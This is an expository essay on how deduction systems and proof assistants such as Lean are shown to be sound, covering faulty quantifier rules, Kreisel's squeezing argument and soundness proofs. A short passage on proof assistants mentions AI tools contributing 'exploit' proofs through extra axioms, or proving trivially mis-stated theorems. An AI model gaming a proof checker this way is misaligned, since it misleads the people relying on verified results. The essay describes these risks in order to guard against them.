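# How formal deduction systems, and the proofs AI systems write in them, are shown to be correct

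## What a deduction system is and how it can go wrong

A formal deduction system is a formal language together with axioms and rules for deriving statements from other statements. The rules concern only the arrangement of symbols, so a computer program can check a derivation line by line without using the symbols' meanings. Logicians built the first such systems to study proof itself. Since the late 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have also written proofs in them for machines to check. The software they use is called a proof assistant. The best-known proof assistants are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light.

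AI systems now write proofs for these programs too. If a program has checked every step, nobody has to read a long machine-written argument or trust the system that wrote it. But the program's acceptance is useful only if the rules never lead from true statements to a false one, and rules that look reasonable can still allow a proof of something false.

### Formulas, rules and derivations

First-order logic is the usual starting point. Its formulas contain letters for objects (a, b), variables (x, y), predicate letters for properties and relations, the identity sign, and a few logical symbols: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there exists". Shapiro and Kouri Kissel, in *Classical First-Order Logic*, compare such a language to English or Swahili, but with simple, explicit rules of composition. The English sentence "John is married, and Mary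 is single, or Joe is crazy" can mean either (A ∧ B) ∨ C or A ∧ (B ∨ C), and the brackets show which is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) uses this example and proves that every formula of its language can be constructed in exactly one way. A checker depends on this, because a rule for "and" applies only to a formula whose main symbol is ∧.

An axiom is a formula that one may write at any point. A rule allows one to derive a new formula from earlier ones. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Systems differ in how much they rely on axioms and how much on rules. Natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski introduced independently in 1934, has few axioms or none and relies on rules, usually one for introducing each logical symbol and one for eliminating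 it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), its distinctive feature is the subproof, a part of a proof that rests on a temporary assumption.

Here is a complete derivation in five lines:

| Line | Formula | Justification | Open assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ∧ B | assumption | line 1 |
| 2 | B | ∧-elimination, from 1 | line 1 |
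| 3 | A | ∧-elimination, from 1 | line 1 |
| 4 | B ∧ A | ∧-introduction, from 2 and 3 | line 1 |
| 5 | (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A) | →-introduction, from 4 | none |

Lines 2 to 4 depend on the assumption that A ∧ B. At line 5, the assumption becomes the "if" part of the formula, and the argument no longer depends on it. Logicians say that this step discharges the assumption, which was open until then. Line 5 is a theorem of the system because it depends on no open assumptions.

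The elimination rule for the quantifier "for all" is simple: from ∀x P(x) one may infer P(t) for any particular t. The introduction rule, which goes from P(x) to ∀x P(x), needs more care. It formalizes a common step in mathematics, where someone writes "let n be a natural number", shows that n has a certain property, and concludes that all natural numbers have it because n was arbitrary. The conclusion follows only if the argument used no special information about n. In the textbook chapter *Natural Deduction for First Order Logic*, the restriction is that x must not be free in any hypothesis that is still open. A variable is free in a formula when no quantifier governs it, as in x = 0, and bound when one does, as in ∀x P(x). So from the assumption ∀x (A(x) ∧ B(x)) one may derive A(x) and then ∀x A(x), because x is only bound in the assumption, which gives no special information about x.

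### Five notions to keep apart

An argument is informally valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, as competent people judge it. For example, every whale is a mammal and Moby is a whale, so Moby is a mammal. People accepted arguments like this long before anyone wrote down a formal system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a deduction system is correct only if its rules correspond to intuitively valid principles of inference. But competent people sometimes disagree about these principles. Intuitionists, who do not hold that every meaningful sentence is either true or not true, reject the classical inference from ¬¬A to A.

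Model-theoretic validity replaces the judgement with a mathematical definition. A structure consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, and an interpretation, which specifies which object each name stands for and which objects each predicate is true of. An argument is valid in this sense if its conclusion is true in every structure where all its premises are true. One structure is therefore enough to show that "something is P, so everything is P" is invalid. If the domain is the numbers 0 and 1, and P is true only of 0, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. Whether this definition captures the informal notion of validity is a separate question. For first-order logic, an argument by the logician Georg Kreisel links the two.

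A deduction system is sound if everything derivable in it is valid or, for a system about a fixed subject such as arithmetic, true in the intended interpretation. A rule for inferring A ∧ B from A and B preserves soundness, since A ∧ B is true in any structure where A and B are both true. A rule for inferring A from A ∨ B would make a system unsound, because in some structures only B is true.

Completeness is the converse of soundness and means that every valid formula is derivable. If the step from ¬¬A to A is removed from the classical rules, A ∨ ¬A is no longer derivable, although it is true in every classical structure. The reduced system is incomplete, but its remaining derivations are still correct. Soundness is therefore the property that matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an accepted proof, because an unsound system can prove false statements, whereas an incomplete one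 only leaves some valid statements unprovable.

A deduction system is consistent if no formula A is derivable along with its negation ¬A. Every sound system is consistent, because no structure makes both A and ¬A true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, first-order logic remains consistent if we add the axiom ∀x ∀y x = y, which means that there is only one object, because everything derivable is then true in a structure with a single object. The system is unsound, though, because the axiom is false of the numbers and of nearly everything else that people reason about.

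### One missing restriction

Suppose that the author of a logic textbook forgets the restriction on introducing "for all". The rule now reads: from P(x), infer ∀x P(x). Basin, Wolff and Smaus (2005), in *First-Order Logic*, a set of course slides, work through the result:

| Line | Formula | Justification | Open assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0 | assumption | line 1 |
| 2 | ∀x x = 0 | ∀-introduction, from 1 (faulty) | line 1 |
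| 3 | x = 0 → ∀x x = 0 | →-introduction, from 2 | none |
| 4 | ∀x (x = 0 → ∀x x = 0) | ∀-introduction, from 3 | none |
| 5 | 0 = 0 → ∀x x = 0 | ∀-elimination, with 0 for x | none |
| 6 | 0 = 0 | identity | none |
| 7 | ∀x x = 0 | →-elimination, from 5 and 6 | none |

Line 7 reads "every number is 0", and it depends on no assumptions. The only error is in line 2, where x is free in an assumption that is still open. x is therefore not arbitrary, because we have just assumed that it is 0. Line 4 uses the same rule correctly, since the assumption has been discharged by then. Someone checking the proof by eye might well hesitate at line 4, because it has two quantifiers on the same letter, and miss the error in line 2.

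The false statement about numbers makes every other statement provable too. Substituting 1 for x in line 7 gives 1 = 0. Ordinary arithmetic also proves ¬(1 = 0), so the system now contains a contradiction. To prove any statement C, assume ¬C. We can still derive both 1 = 0 and ¬(1 = 0) under that assumption. The introduction rule for "not" lets us reject any assumption under which we can derive a contradiction, even if the assumption played no part in deriving it. So ¬¬C follows, and classical logic then gives C. The system can therefore prove, for example, both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation.

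Logicians call this *ex falso quodlibet*, or explosion. Some object to it because C may have nothing to do with the contradiction, and they have built paraconsistent systems, in which it fails. In classical logic it holds, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, a set of premises is consistent exactly when at least one sentence cannot be derived from it. A classical system that proves one contradiction therefore proves every sentence, so a proof in it is no evidence that a sentence is true.

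A search for contradictions might not have exposed the faulty rule. The contradiction above needed arithmetic, which supplied ¬(1 = 0). In pure logic, with no axioms about numbers, the faulty rule is consistent, so a search for a contradiction would never find one. The rule is consistent because it never leads from a true statement to a false one in a world with a single object, where "x is P" and "everything is P" are equivalent.

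The generalisation rule needs another restriction besides the ban on open assumptions. The Stanford system states its rule with names instead of free variables, and requires that the name being generalised on appear neither in the premises nor in the formula left after the variable replaces it. Without the second requirement, one could prove in two lines that everything is identical to a. The first line is a = a, an instance of the identity rule. The second replaces only the first a with x and generalises to get ∀x x = a. The ban on open assumptions doesn't block this proof, because it has none.

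Similar mistakes have appeared in print. Irving Copi's textbook *Symbolic Logic* (1954) contained an incorrect rule for generalising. William Tuthill Parry's note *Comments on a variant form of natural deduction* (1965) records what happened next. In 1956 Copi published a variant of the system in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which was also incorrect. In February 1957 Parry sent him a four-line fallacious derivation and a proposed repair, and the third printing of the book, in 1958, had a corrected rule. Combining the 1958 correction with the 1956 variant still does not give a correct system. The correction in the book concerned how one variable replaces another and did not change the treatment of open assumptions, so Copi's error was related to the one worked through above but not identical to it.

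Copi was not unusually careless. *Forty years of "unnatural" natural deduction and quantification* (Anellis, 1991) describes how Quine, Suppes, Leblanc and Copi tried, from the late 1950s to the late 1960s, to find quantifier rules that were both simple and correct. Gentzen's and Jaśkowski's rules were complex, and the errors in Copi's book arose when he tried to state simpler ones. The episode is fairly good evidence that inspecting rules one at a time is not enough, even when specialists do it, because the fault often lies in how a rule interacts with a restriction stated elsewhere. Nor would any number of years without a discovered error have shown that the 1954 system was correct, though a four-line derivation was enough to show that it was wrong.

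### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant applies rules like these mechanically, in a richer system than first-order logic. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such assistant, Lean, for mathematicians who have never used it. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in a fairly readable programming language, with the help of small proof-finding programs called tactics. Lean translates all of this into a minimal core language. A comparatively small program called the kernel then checks that the translated proof correctly deduces the stated theorem from accepted axioms and earlier results. An AI prover takes the place of the human author. It receives a formal statement and submits an attempted proof, which Lean accepts or rejects. After a rejection it can try again, thousands of times if necessary. The kernel's check does not depend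 on how the prover found the proof, so a prover that is usually wrong can still be useful.

A gap in the rules matters more when an automatic search is looking for proofs. A student who derived "everything is identical to a" using Copi's first printing would have seen that it was absurd and looked for the mistake. An automatic search that keeps whatever passes does not reject absurd conclusions, and if a false proof is shorter than a true one, it may well find the false one first. A project by Bolan and colleagues, which had more than fifty contributors and used many automated tools, settled 22,028,942 questions about whether one algebraic law implies another. To guard against "exploit" proofs, such as an AI tool might contribute, they ran an additional checker to ensure that no proof used axioms from outside a small trusted set, since a contributor who can add an axiom can prove anything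 by assuming it.

Even in that project, Lean did not check all 22 million results. The contributors formalised a generating set of 597,582 implications and non-implications, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest from these.

### Three questions

An accepted proof deserves belief only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

A deduction system can go wrong because its rules are wrong, as in the seven-line proof that every number is 0. A correctly working program that applied the textbook's faulty rule exactly as written would accept every line of that proof.

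Even when the rules are sound, a programmer can make a mistake in implementing them. A second bad proof in the slides by Basin and colleagues shows one such mistake. It starts from ∀x ¬∀y x = y, "no object is identical to everything", which is true wherever there are at least two objects. The elimination rule for "for all" lets us replace x with any term. Replacing it with y gives ¬∀y y = y, "not everything is identical to itself", which is always false. The rule is sound, but the substitution is wrong because the quantifier ∀y captures the new y, which is unrelated to it. The bound variable has to be renamed first. An error that lets a checker accept a proof of a falsehood is called a soundness bug. Bolan and colleagues call such bugs in kernels rare but not non-existent, and describe a Lean proof as trustworthy "modulo" the correctness of the kernel. This is one reason to keep kernels small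 and to check proofs again with separate programs.

A formal statement may not express what its author meant. Suppose somebody wants a proof that there is a prime number greater than 100. The right formula is ∃n (prime(n) ∧ n > 100). Getting one symbol wrong gives ∃n (prime(n) → n > 100), which is trivial to prove by taking n = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the conditional holds, and the proof needs no facts about large primes. An AI prover given the second formula would return a proof at once, and the kernel would correctly accept it. Some AI tools built into code editors can also write or change theorem statements. Bolan and colleagues know of only one check for such errors, which is for a person to read the statement.

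## The argument that formal derivability matches informal validity

Logicians could tell that Copi's rules were wrong because the rules allowed a derivation whose conclusion did not follow from its premises. They were comparing the system with a notion of validity they already had. This comparison covers only the derivations somebody has thought of, so a proof that the system agrees with informal validity in every case would be much better. It is not obvious that one could exist, since derivability has an exact definition and informal validity does not. Georg Kreisel thought it could. His paper *Informal rigour and completeness proofs* (1967) contains a short argument that the derivable sentences of first-order logic are exactly the informally valid ones. Philosophers now call it the squeezing argument.

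### Kreisel's three steps

Kreisel compared three properties that a first-order sentence can have, which Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, reconstruct from four of his works of the 1960s. A sentence is derivable if a standard deduction system yields it with no open assumptions. It is informally valid if it is true in all structures, and here Kreisel left open what exactly may count as a structure. It is model-theoretically valid if it is true in every structure whose domain is a set, meaning a collection that mathematicians can treat as a single object. The argument then runs:

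1. Every derivable sentence is informally valid (the soundness premise).
2. Every informally valid sentence is model-theoretically valid (the counterexample premise).
3. Every model-theoretically valid sentence is derivable (Gödel's completeness theorem).

The steps form a circle, so a sentence with one of these properties has all of them. The counterexample premise is equivalent to the claim that a sentence is not informally valid if it is false in some set-sized structure.

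Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains why the completeness theorem matters so much, using an example where no such theorem holds. Every man over seven feet is tall, and every tall man is over five feet. These exact limits bound the vague word "tall", but they don't settle which of the many men between five and seven feet are tall. In first-order logic, the completeness theorem shows that every argument that meets the generous standard (no set-sized counterexample) also meets the strict one (a derivation). Informal validity lies between the two standards, so it coincides with both.

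### The universe of all sets

The distinction between all structures and all set-sized structures matters because there is no set of all sets. If there were, it would have a subset containing exactly the sets that are not members of themselves, and that subset would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. The universe of sets is therefore too large to be the domain of a structure in the official sense, yet set theorists make claims about all sets. The definitions alone don't rule out a sentence that is true in every set-sized structure, and so counts as valid, but is false of the universe of sets.

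The squeezing argument shows that a sentence with no set-sized counterexample cannot be false of all the sets together. By the completeness theorem, such a sentence is derivable. The rules of derivation are correct for any objects, including all the sets together, so the sentence is true of them.

Kreisel also gave a more mathematical argument for the same conclusion. Set theorists picture the sets in levels, where each level is itself a set and contains sets built from members at lower levels. By a theorem called the reflection principle, any given sentence that is true of the whole universe of sets is also true at some level. So if A is false of the universe, ¬A is true of it and therefore true at some level, and that level is a set-sized counterexample to A.

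Most commentators have taken Kreisel's "all structures" to mean structures whose domains may be proper classes, which are collections too large to be sets. Dean and Kurokawa doubt this because Kreisel was interested in a notion of validity that mathematicians had used since at least the middle of the nineteenth century. Mathematicians distinguished sets from classes only after they discovered the set-theoretic paradoxes around 1900. Kreisel's argument does not depend on which reading is right, as long as the rules are correct for whatever one counts as a structure.

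### What supports each step

Kreisel supported the soundness premise partly by appealing to history. Gottlob Frege published rules for logic in 1879, when logicians had forgotten Bernard Bolzano's earlier definition of consequence and Alfred Tarski had not yet given his. Logicians still recognised Frege's rules as valid, so they must have had a notion of validity to judge them by. Kreisel treats the premise as an axiom in one presentation, and in another he derives it by induction on the length of derivations from the weaker assumption that each rule leads from valid sentences to valid sentences.

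Competent people have also accepted principles that turned out to be faulty. Frege's later system included a law about the extensions of concepts, which he accepted, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it led to a contradiction. Copi's rules for quantifiers are a smaller example. Recognition by competent people seems to be excellent evidence for a rule like the one from A ∧ B to A, but weaker evidence for rules with several restrictions. The other two steps of the argument would not expose such a mistake. If someone adds the unrestricted rule for introducing "for all" to a complete system, every valid sentence is still derivable, so the completeness theorem still holds. Only the soundness premise becomes false, because the system now derives invalid sentences as well.

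Kreisel said very little in favour of the counterexample premise. He thought that anyone who takes for granted that logic applies to mathematical structures accepts it. Smith supports it with a weaker assumption, which concerns only counterexamples made of natural numbers. For example, the inference from "something is P" to "everything is P" fails if P means "is even", and one can agree with that without having a view about the size of the set-theoretic universe.

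Counterexamples of this kind are enough because the usual textbook proof of the completeness theorem constructs, for any sentence A that is not derivable, a structure in which A is false. Since A is not derivable, one can assume ¬A without contradiction, and one starts a list with it. One then goes through all the sentences of the language in order, adding each sentence if the result is still consistent and its negation if not. With every added sentence of the form "something is P", one also adds P(c) for a new name c. The completed list contains every sentence of the language or its negation, and it describes a structure. The objects are the names, with two names counting as one object if the list contains an identity between them, and P is true of c exactly when P(c) is on the list. Since ¬A is on the list, A is false in this structure.

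One can number the names, so a counterexample in the natural numbers always exists. If the language has an identity sign, one must also allow domains that contain only some of the numbers, because "there are at least two things" is true of the natural numbers but is not derivable.

Later work reduced the assumptions further. Paul Bernays showed that the counterexample can always use predicates definable in first-order arithmetic. By the early 1950s logicians knew that simpler predicates suffice, those that a computer program can decide if it may revise its answer a finite number of times. Predicates that a program can decide without revising its answer do not suffice. The theorem also needs very little set theory. Dean and Kurokawa point out that, over a weak theory of computable sets, it is equivalent to the principle that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each point has an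 infinite path. Someone suspicious of large infinite sets can therefore still accept the argument, and Kreisel thought this made its conclusion more convincing.

### Etchemendy on Tarski's definition

The model-theoretic definition goes back to a 1936 paper by Tarski, although the version now in textbooks may not have appeared in print until 1956. Roughly, a conclusion follows from its premises if no reinterpretation of the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. John Etchemendy attacked this analysis in *The Concept of Logical Consequence* (1990). We ordinarily think that the premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion. Tarski's definition requires only that no such reinterpretation exists, and Etchemendy objects that this could be true for reasons unrelated to logic.

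One of his examples concerns the number of things that exist. Some relations, such as "is smaller than", are transitive and never hold between a thing and itself. In a finite domain, every such relation has a minimal element, meaning something to which nothing bears the relation, because a search for smaller and smaller things has to end. In an infinite domain, there may be no minimal element. For example, there is no smallest integer. If there were only finitely many objects, "every such relation has a minimal element" would be true under every interpretation, and Tarski's definition would count it as a logical truth. But it is hard to believe that the sentence would become a truth of logic merely because the world contained fewer things.

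As Dean and Kurokawa explain, Etchemendy himself accepts Kreisel's argument that Tarski's definition does not count too many first-order sentences as valid. By the completeness theorem, a sentence that is true in every structure is derivable. Whatever is derivable is intuitively valid, so a sentence that is true in every structure is too. The argument assumes that there are infinitely many objects from which to build counterexamples. Someone who denied this would also have to give up the completeness theorem, but the natural numbers are enough.

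Etchemendy also thinks the definition may count too few arguments as valid. From "0 is P", "1 is P", "2 is P" and so on, it seems to follow that every natural number is P. In first-order logic this inference is invalid, since some structures satisfy all the usual first-order axioms of arithmetic but contain extra objects after all the ordinary numbers. Dean and Kurokawa suggest that Kreisel could have denied that the inference belongs to logic, because it depends on which numbers there are and not only on the meaning of "every". This reply seems right if "number" is an ordinary predicate open to reinterpretation, but it relies on first deciding which words are logical.

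The completeness theorem also seems to weaken the original complaint about guarantees. Nobody can examine every structure the definition covers, but any first-order sentence that is true in all of them has a finite derivation, which a person can follow step by step. The derivation gives the guarantee Etchemendy was looking for, provided we can recognise each rule as valid.

### Which informal notion the argument captures

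Hartry Field, who gave the squeezing argument its name, described its conclusion as being about "the intuitive notion of validity". Smith thinks this claims too much, because people's untutored ideas about validity conflict. For example, some people accept explosion and others reject it. Many people would also hesitate to call "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" logically valid, even though on a common philosophical view the premise cannot be true without the conclusion. Smith doubts that questions about such cases have definite answers before somebody starts to theorise.

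He therefore places the notion that Kreisel squeezed at an intermediate stage. We begin with a jumble of ideas about what follows from what. We then decide that validity should depend on form alone, that "case" should mean a way of making sentences true or false, and that the logical words should have their classical meanings. These decisions make explosion valid and the inference about water invalid. They still leave much vague, including which structures exist. Kreisel's argument shows that no further decisions are necessary, because the informal notion already picks out the same first-order arguments as the exact definition.

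On this reading, the argument gives no reason to prefer classical logic to its rivals. Stephen Read made a related point in 1994, which Dean and Kurokawa quote. Any logician who finds a deduction system intuitively sound and has a completeness proof for it can make their own squeezing argument. An intuitionist with a suitable completeness proof could reach a different result from Kreisel's, with no mistake in either argument. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* goes further and concludes that such arguments fail to capture a single informal notion of validity, even within one logical system.

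The argument still applies for most mathematicians, because they reason classically. When they ask whether a classical proof deserves belief, they already accept the decisions that Smith describes. An intuitionist could agree that the same proof follows the classical rules and still not believe the theorem.

### One deduction system with four semantics

*Validity, the Squeezing Argument and Alternative Semantic Systems* (Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes, 2010) questions the counterexample premise. Its example is the logic of Aristotle's syllogisms, whose sentences have only four forms: "all x are y", "no x is y", "some x is y" and "some x is not y". John Corcoran turned Aristotle's procedure into a formal deduction system and proved it sound and complete for a semantics in which each term stands for a non-empty set. "All x are y" is true in this semantics if the set for x is a subset of the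 set for y.

The same deduction system is also sound and complete for three different semantics. One comes from Leibniz, who gave each term a pair of whole numbers with no common factor. "All x are y" is true if each of y's numbers divides x's corresponding number. "No x is y" is true if either term's first number shares a factor with the other term's second number.

Suppose that "animal" has the pair (2, 3), "human" has (10, 21) and "stone" has (3, 5). All humans are animals, because 2 divides 10 and 3 divides 21. No animal is a stone, because the second number for "animal" and the first number for "stone" share the factor 3. It follows that no human is a stone, and the pairs satisfy this conclusion too, because 21 is also a multiple of 3. In general, when all x are y, the numbers for x contain every factor of the corresponding numbers for y, so a shared factor that makes "no y is z" true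 also makes "no x is z" true.

The remaining two semantics use a kind of algebraic ordering and the models of a small first-order theory. All four semantics agree about every argument in Aristotle's language, but they differ when the language is extended. Leibniz's numbers stop working once the language has negative terms such as "non-human", whereas sets still work. If the language allows "all x are x", sets make this sentence true automatically, but Corcoran's rules do not derive it. The semantics based on the first-order theory still fits the rules. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes conclude that the four cannot all have been adequate accounts of validity even before the language was extended. A completeness proof does not show which of them is adequate. If a semantics contains structures that represent no real possibility, a counterexample from it might not show that an argument is invalid.

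Their warning is good, but it does little to weaken Kreisel's argument, which requires only one class of structures whose counterexamples are genuine, even if other classes fit the same rules. For first-order logic, Smith's natural numbers provide such a class, because each counterexample amounts to an argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. Something similar seems true of Aristotle's logic. "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs" is a genuine counterexample to its form, whatever one thinks about sets as meanings. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes reply in effect that validity is a general notion, which should not depend on the language. But Kreisel's conclusion covers only first-order sentences, and they concede that a squeezing argument may succeed where there are compelling reasons for the choice of structures.

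### Validity as truth under all substitutions

In *The Substitutional Analysis of Logical Consequence* (2020), Volker Halbach tries to replace the informal notion in the middle of the argument with an exact one. He calls a sentence logically true if it remains true under every substitution for its non-logical expressions. A substitution may replace a predicate letter with any formula of the language, and may restrict the quantifiers to some of the objects. An argument is valid if no such substitution makes its premises true and its conclusion false.

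In the substitutional analysis, one permitted substitution leaves everything as it is, so a logically true sentence of set theory is true of all sets, with no need for a structure that has them all as its domain. The same substitution shows directly that logical consequence preserves truth, which Kreisel's account shows by way of derivability. In *Formal Notes on the Substitutional Analysis of Logical Consequence*, Halbach shows that his notion holds in exactly the same cases as first-order provability and model-theoretic consequence.

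Dean and Kurokawa think that Kreisel would not have welcomed the replacement. It turns his two informal premises into theorems, and anyone who relies on those theorems must already be able to recognise a valid proof. It also needs stronger assumptions. Halbach adds an undefined notion of satisfaction, and axioms for it, to set theory, and the resulting theory proves more about sets than set theory does alone. Kreisel's version requires only the completeness theorem and an undefined predicate for validity. Halbach expects a good analysis of validity to be obviously adequate without an ingenious proof, whereas Kreisel thought the proof was necessary because the agreement is not obvious.

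Halbach's account is probably the better definition, because it makes clear why validity should imply truth. But it adds little reason to trust a particular set of rules, since someone must still show that no derivable sentence has a false substitution instance.

### Infinitely many planets

All of this concerns arguments that first-order logic can express. Paseau and Griffiths (2021), in *Is English consequence compact?*, argue that first-order logic cannot express some valid arguments in English. Their example has infinitely many premises: there is at least one planet, there are at least two planets, and so on for every whole number. The conclusion is that there are infinitely many planets.

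The conclusion seems to follow from the premises, but it does not follow from any finite number of them. If there were exactly a million planets, for example, the first million premises would be true and the conclusion false. A logic is compact if whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from finitely many of them, so English is not compact if the argument is valid. First-order logic is compact, as is every logic with a sound and complete deduction system, because a derivation has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many premises. Because first-order logic is compact, none of its sentences means "there are infinitely many planets". If one did, the argument would be valid in first-order logic, and the conclusion would follow from finitely many of the premises, which it does not.

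One objection is that the argument may be valid as mathematics but not as logic. Paseau and Griffiths reply that a mathematically valid argument can be made logically valid by adding the mathematical facts as premises. They argue that even with an added premise about what "infinite" means, the argument still requires infinitely many of its original premises. Another objection is that nobody can take in infinitely many premises, so we really understand the argument through a short description of it. Paseau and Griffiths agree, but say that how we come to see that something follows is a separate matter from whether it follows.

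Paseau and Griffiths have a good case against treating first-order logic as the whole of logic. Their case does not refute Kreisel, whose conclusion covers only first-order sentences. It also gives no reason to distrust a proof that a checker has accepted, because they describe valid arguments that a deduction system leaves out. In practice, someone using a proof assistant would state the single premise "for every number n, there are at least n planets" and derive the conclusion from it, in a language that can express both.

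### Where the third step fails

Such a language usually has quantifiers over properties as well as objects. In second-order logic one can write "there is a property that…" and "for every property…". On the full semantics, these quantifiers range over every collection of objects in the domain, whether or not any formula defines it. The language can express "there are infinitely many planets", and the argument with infinitely many premises is valid in it. Second-order logic is therefore not compact, and no sound deduction system derives every conclusion from the premises that imply it.

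In second-order logic, the completeness theorem fails even for single sentences. A second-order sentence N, a version of Peano's axioms, is true only in structures with exactly the same form as the natural numbers. An arithmetical sentence S is therefore true if and only if N → S is valid. If a deduction system derived all the valid second-order sentences and no others, a computer program could go through its derivations and list every S for which N → S is derived. The list would contain all the true sentences of arithmetic and no false ones. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can produce such a list.

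The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers has either as many members as there are natural numbers or as many as there are real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard first-order axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Kreisel pointed out that the second-order version of Zermelo's axioms does settle it. Either the hypothesis is true in every structure satisfying those axioms or its negation is, though nobody knows which. Etchemendy sees this as a reason to doubt the model-theoretic definition beyond first-order logic, because the definition turns an open question about infinite sets into a question about what is logically valid.

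Kreisel's first two steps may still be correct for second-order logic: derivable sentences are informally valid, and informally valid sentences have no set-sized counterexample. But some sentences that have no set-sized counterexample are not derivable in a given system, and the argument does not determine which of these are informally valid.

Leon Henkin proved in 1950 that higher-order logic is complete under a different semantics, in which the quantifiers over properties need only range over some of the properties, as long as these include all the definable ones. This restores the third step of the squeezing argument but casts doubt on the counterexample premise, because a structure in which "every property" leaves out some properties may not be a genuine counterexample to a claim about every property. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes warned about this situation, and their objection seems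 decisive here, at least for people who mean the quantifiers to range over all properties.

### What remains for proof assistants

HOL Light and the most common form of Isabelle use higher-order logic. Lean and Rocq use dependent type theories, in which a type can depend on a mathematical object, as the type of lists of length n depends on n. All of these systems can express enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, so each leaves underivable some sentences that are true on their intended reading. Kreisel's argument does not show that derivability in these systems matches an informal notion.

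A mathematician who wants to believe a particular theorem can accept that, because this requires only that derivable sentences be true, and the completeness theorem does not help to show that they are. But even in first-order logic, the squeezing argument assumes the soundness premise and does not prove it. First-order logic does have a fixed set of sentences that a deduction system should derive. Any two systems for it that are both sound and complete derive exactly the same sentences, so if one derives a sentence that the other cannot, at least one of them is unsound or incomplete. When Lean's logic proves something that another system's logic cannot, the reason may only be that Lean's logic is stronger.

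A proof system can keep the benefit of Kreisel's squeezing argument by using first-order logic and putting the additional strength into axioms. The proof assistant Mizar does this with axioms for set theory. Many logicians believe that every mathematical proof can take this form, a view that Paseau and Griffiths mention as Hilbert's thesis. The squeezing argument then covers the logical steps but not the axioms of set theory, which aren't informally valid because they are false in many structures. People accept these axioms because they think they are true of sets.

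In a type theory, the logic is harder to separate from the assumptions, and some of the rules are far less familiar than Frege's. Lean and Rocq allow users to define a new type by saying how to construct its elements. The natural numbers are introduced this way, but some definitions of this kind would lead to a contradiction. Suppose someone defines a type B whose elements are constructed from proofs that B has no elements. Any element of B would contain a proof that B has none, which is a contradiction, so B has no elements. But this reasoning is itself a proof that B has no elements, so it can be used to construct an element of B.

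Both systems reject the definition because they restrict where a type may appear in the description of its own elements. This restriction has the same role as the ban on open assumptions in the rule for "for all". If it were left out, a reader could easily inspect the rules and find them all acceptable. Besides inspecting rules of this kind, logicians interpret the types as sets or other mathematical objects and try to prove that every rule is correct under that interpretation.

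## Mathematical proofs of soundness and what they must assume

A soundness proof has to cover every derivation in a system, and there are infinitely many, so logicians argue by induction on the number of lines. They choose a property, such as truth, and show for each rule that if the earlier lines have the property, the new line has it too. Every line of every derivation therefore has the property.

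### Two rules, case by case

One small proof system allows any formula as an assumption and has two rules. Modus ponens (→-elimination) gives B from A → B and A. Universal generalisation (∀-introduction) gives ∀x A(x) from A(x), provided x is not free in any open assumption.

A formula such as x = 0 is true or false only under an assignment, which specifies the object each variable stands for. We call a line correct if its formula is true under every combination of structure and assignment that makes the line's open assumptions true. The theorem is that every line of every derivation is correct. A line that introduces an assumption is correct because its formula is one of its own open assumptions.

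For modus ponens, suppose that the lines A → B and A are correct, and take any structure and assignment that make their open assumptions true. Then A → B and A are both true, so B is true by the definition of truth for "→".

For universal generalisation, suppose that the line A(x) is correct, and take any structure and assignment that make its open assumptions true. Let d be any object in the domain, and change the assignment so that x stands for d. The open assumptions remain true because x is not free in them. Since the line is correct, A(x) is true under the changed assignment. This holds for every d in the domain, so ∀x A(x) is true under the original assignment.

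The soundness proof for a richer system needs another case for each additional rule or axiom. The case for generalisation uses the restriction at only one point, where the open assumptions have to remain true when the value of the variable changes. Without the restriction, the proof fails there. In the seven-line derivation of "every number is 0", the open assumption was x = 0, which is true when x stands for 0 but false when x stands for 1, so the failed proof supplies a counterexample to the unrestricted rule.

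The version of the rule that uses names fails in a different place if the name is allowed to remain in the generalised formula. To justify inferring ∀x x = a from a = a, we would let a stand for an arbitrary object d. But this changes both sides of the identity, so we learn only that d is identical to d. A careful attempt at an inductive proof should expose errors like Copi's, because each case has to take account of restrictions stated elsewhere in the system.

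### Using a rule to justify itself

Both cases rely on the rule they are supposed to justify. The step from "if A is true, then B is true" and "A is true" to "B is true" is modus ponens, and the argument about an arbitrary d is universal generalisation. We took these steps in the metatheory, the theory in which we reason about the small system, but they are the same kinds of step. Philosophers call such a proof rule-circular, because one can follow it only by reasoning with the rule it justifies. It is not circular in the ordinary way, because it does not assume as a premise that modus ponens is sound.

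Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows that no number of premises can replace the act of drawing a conclusion from them. The Tortoise accepts two premises, A and B, but not the conclusion Z. Achilles persuades him to accept a third premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still does not accept Z, and asks for a fourth premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Similarly, a proof assistant needs rules as well as axioms, because without rules it could derive only the axioms.

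Susan Haack, in *The Justification of Deduction* (1976), objects that rule-circular proofs are too easy to find. Her example is the fallacious rule of inferring A from A → B and B, which would let us conclude that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". Someone who reasons with this rule could "prove" it sound as follows. Suppose that A → B and B are true. Then if A is true, B is true. B is true, so A is true. The last step uses the fallacious rule, just as the argument that modus ponens is sound uses modus ponens.

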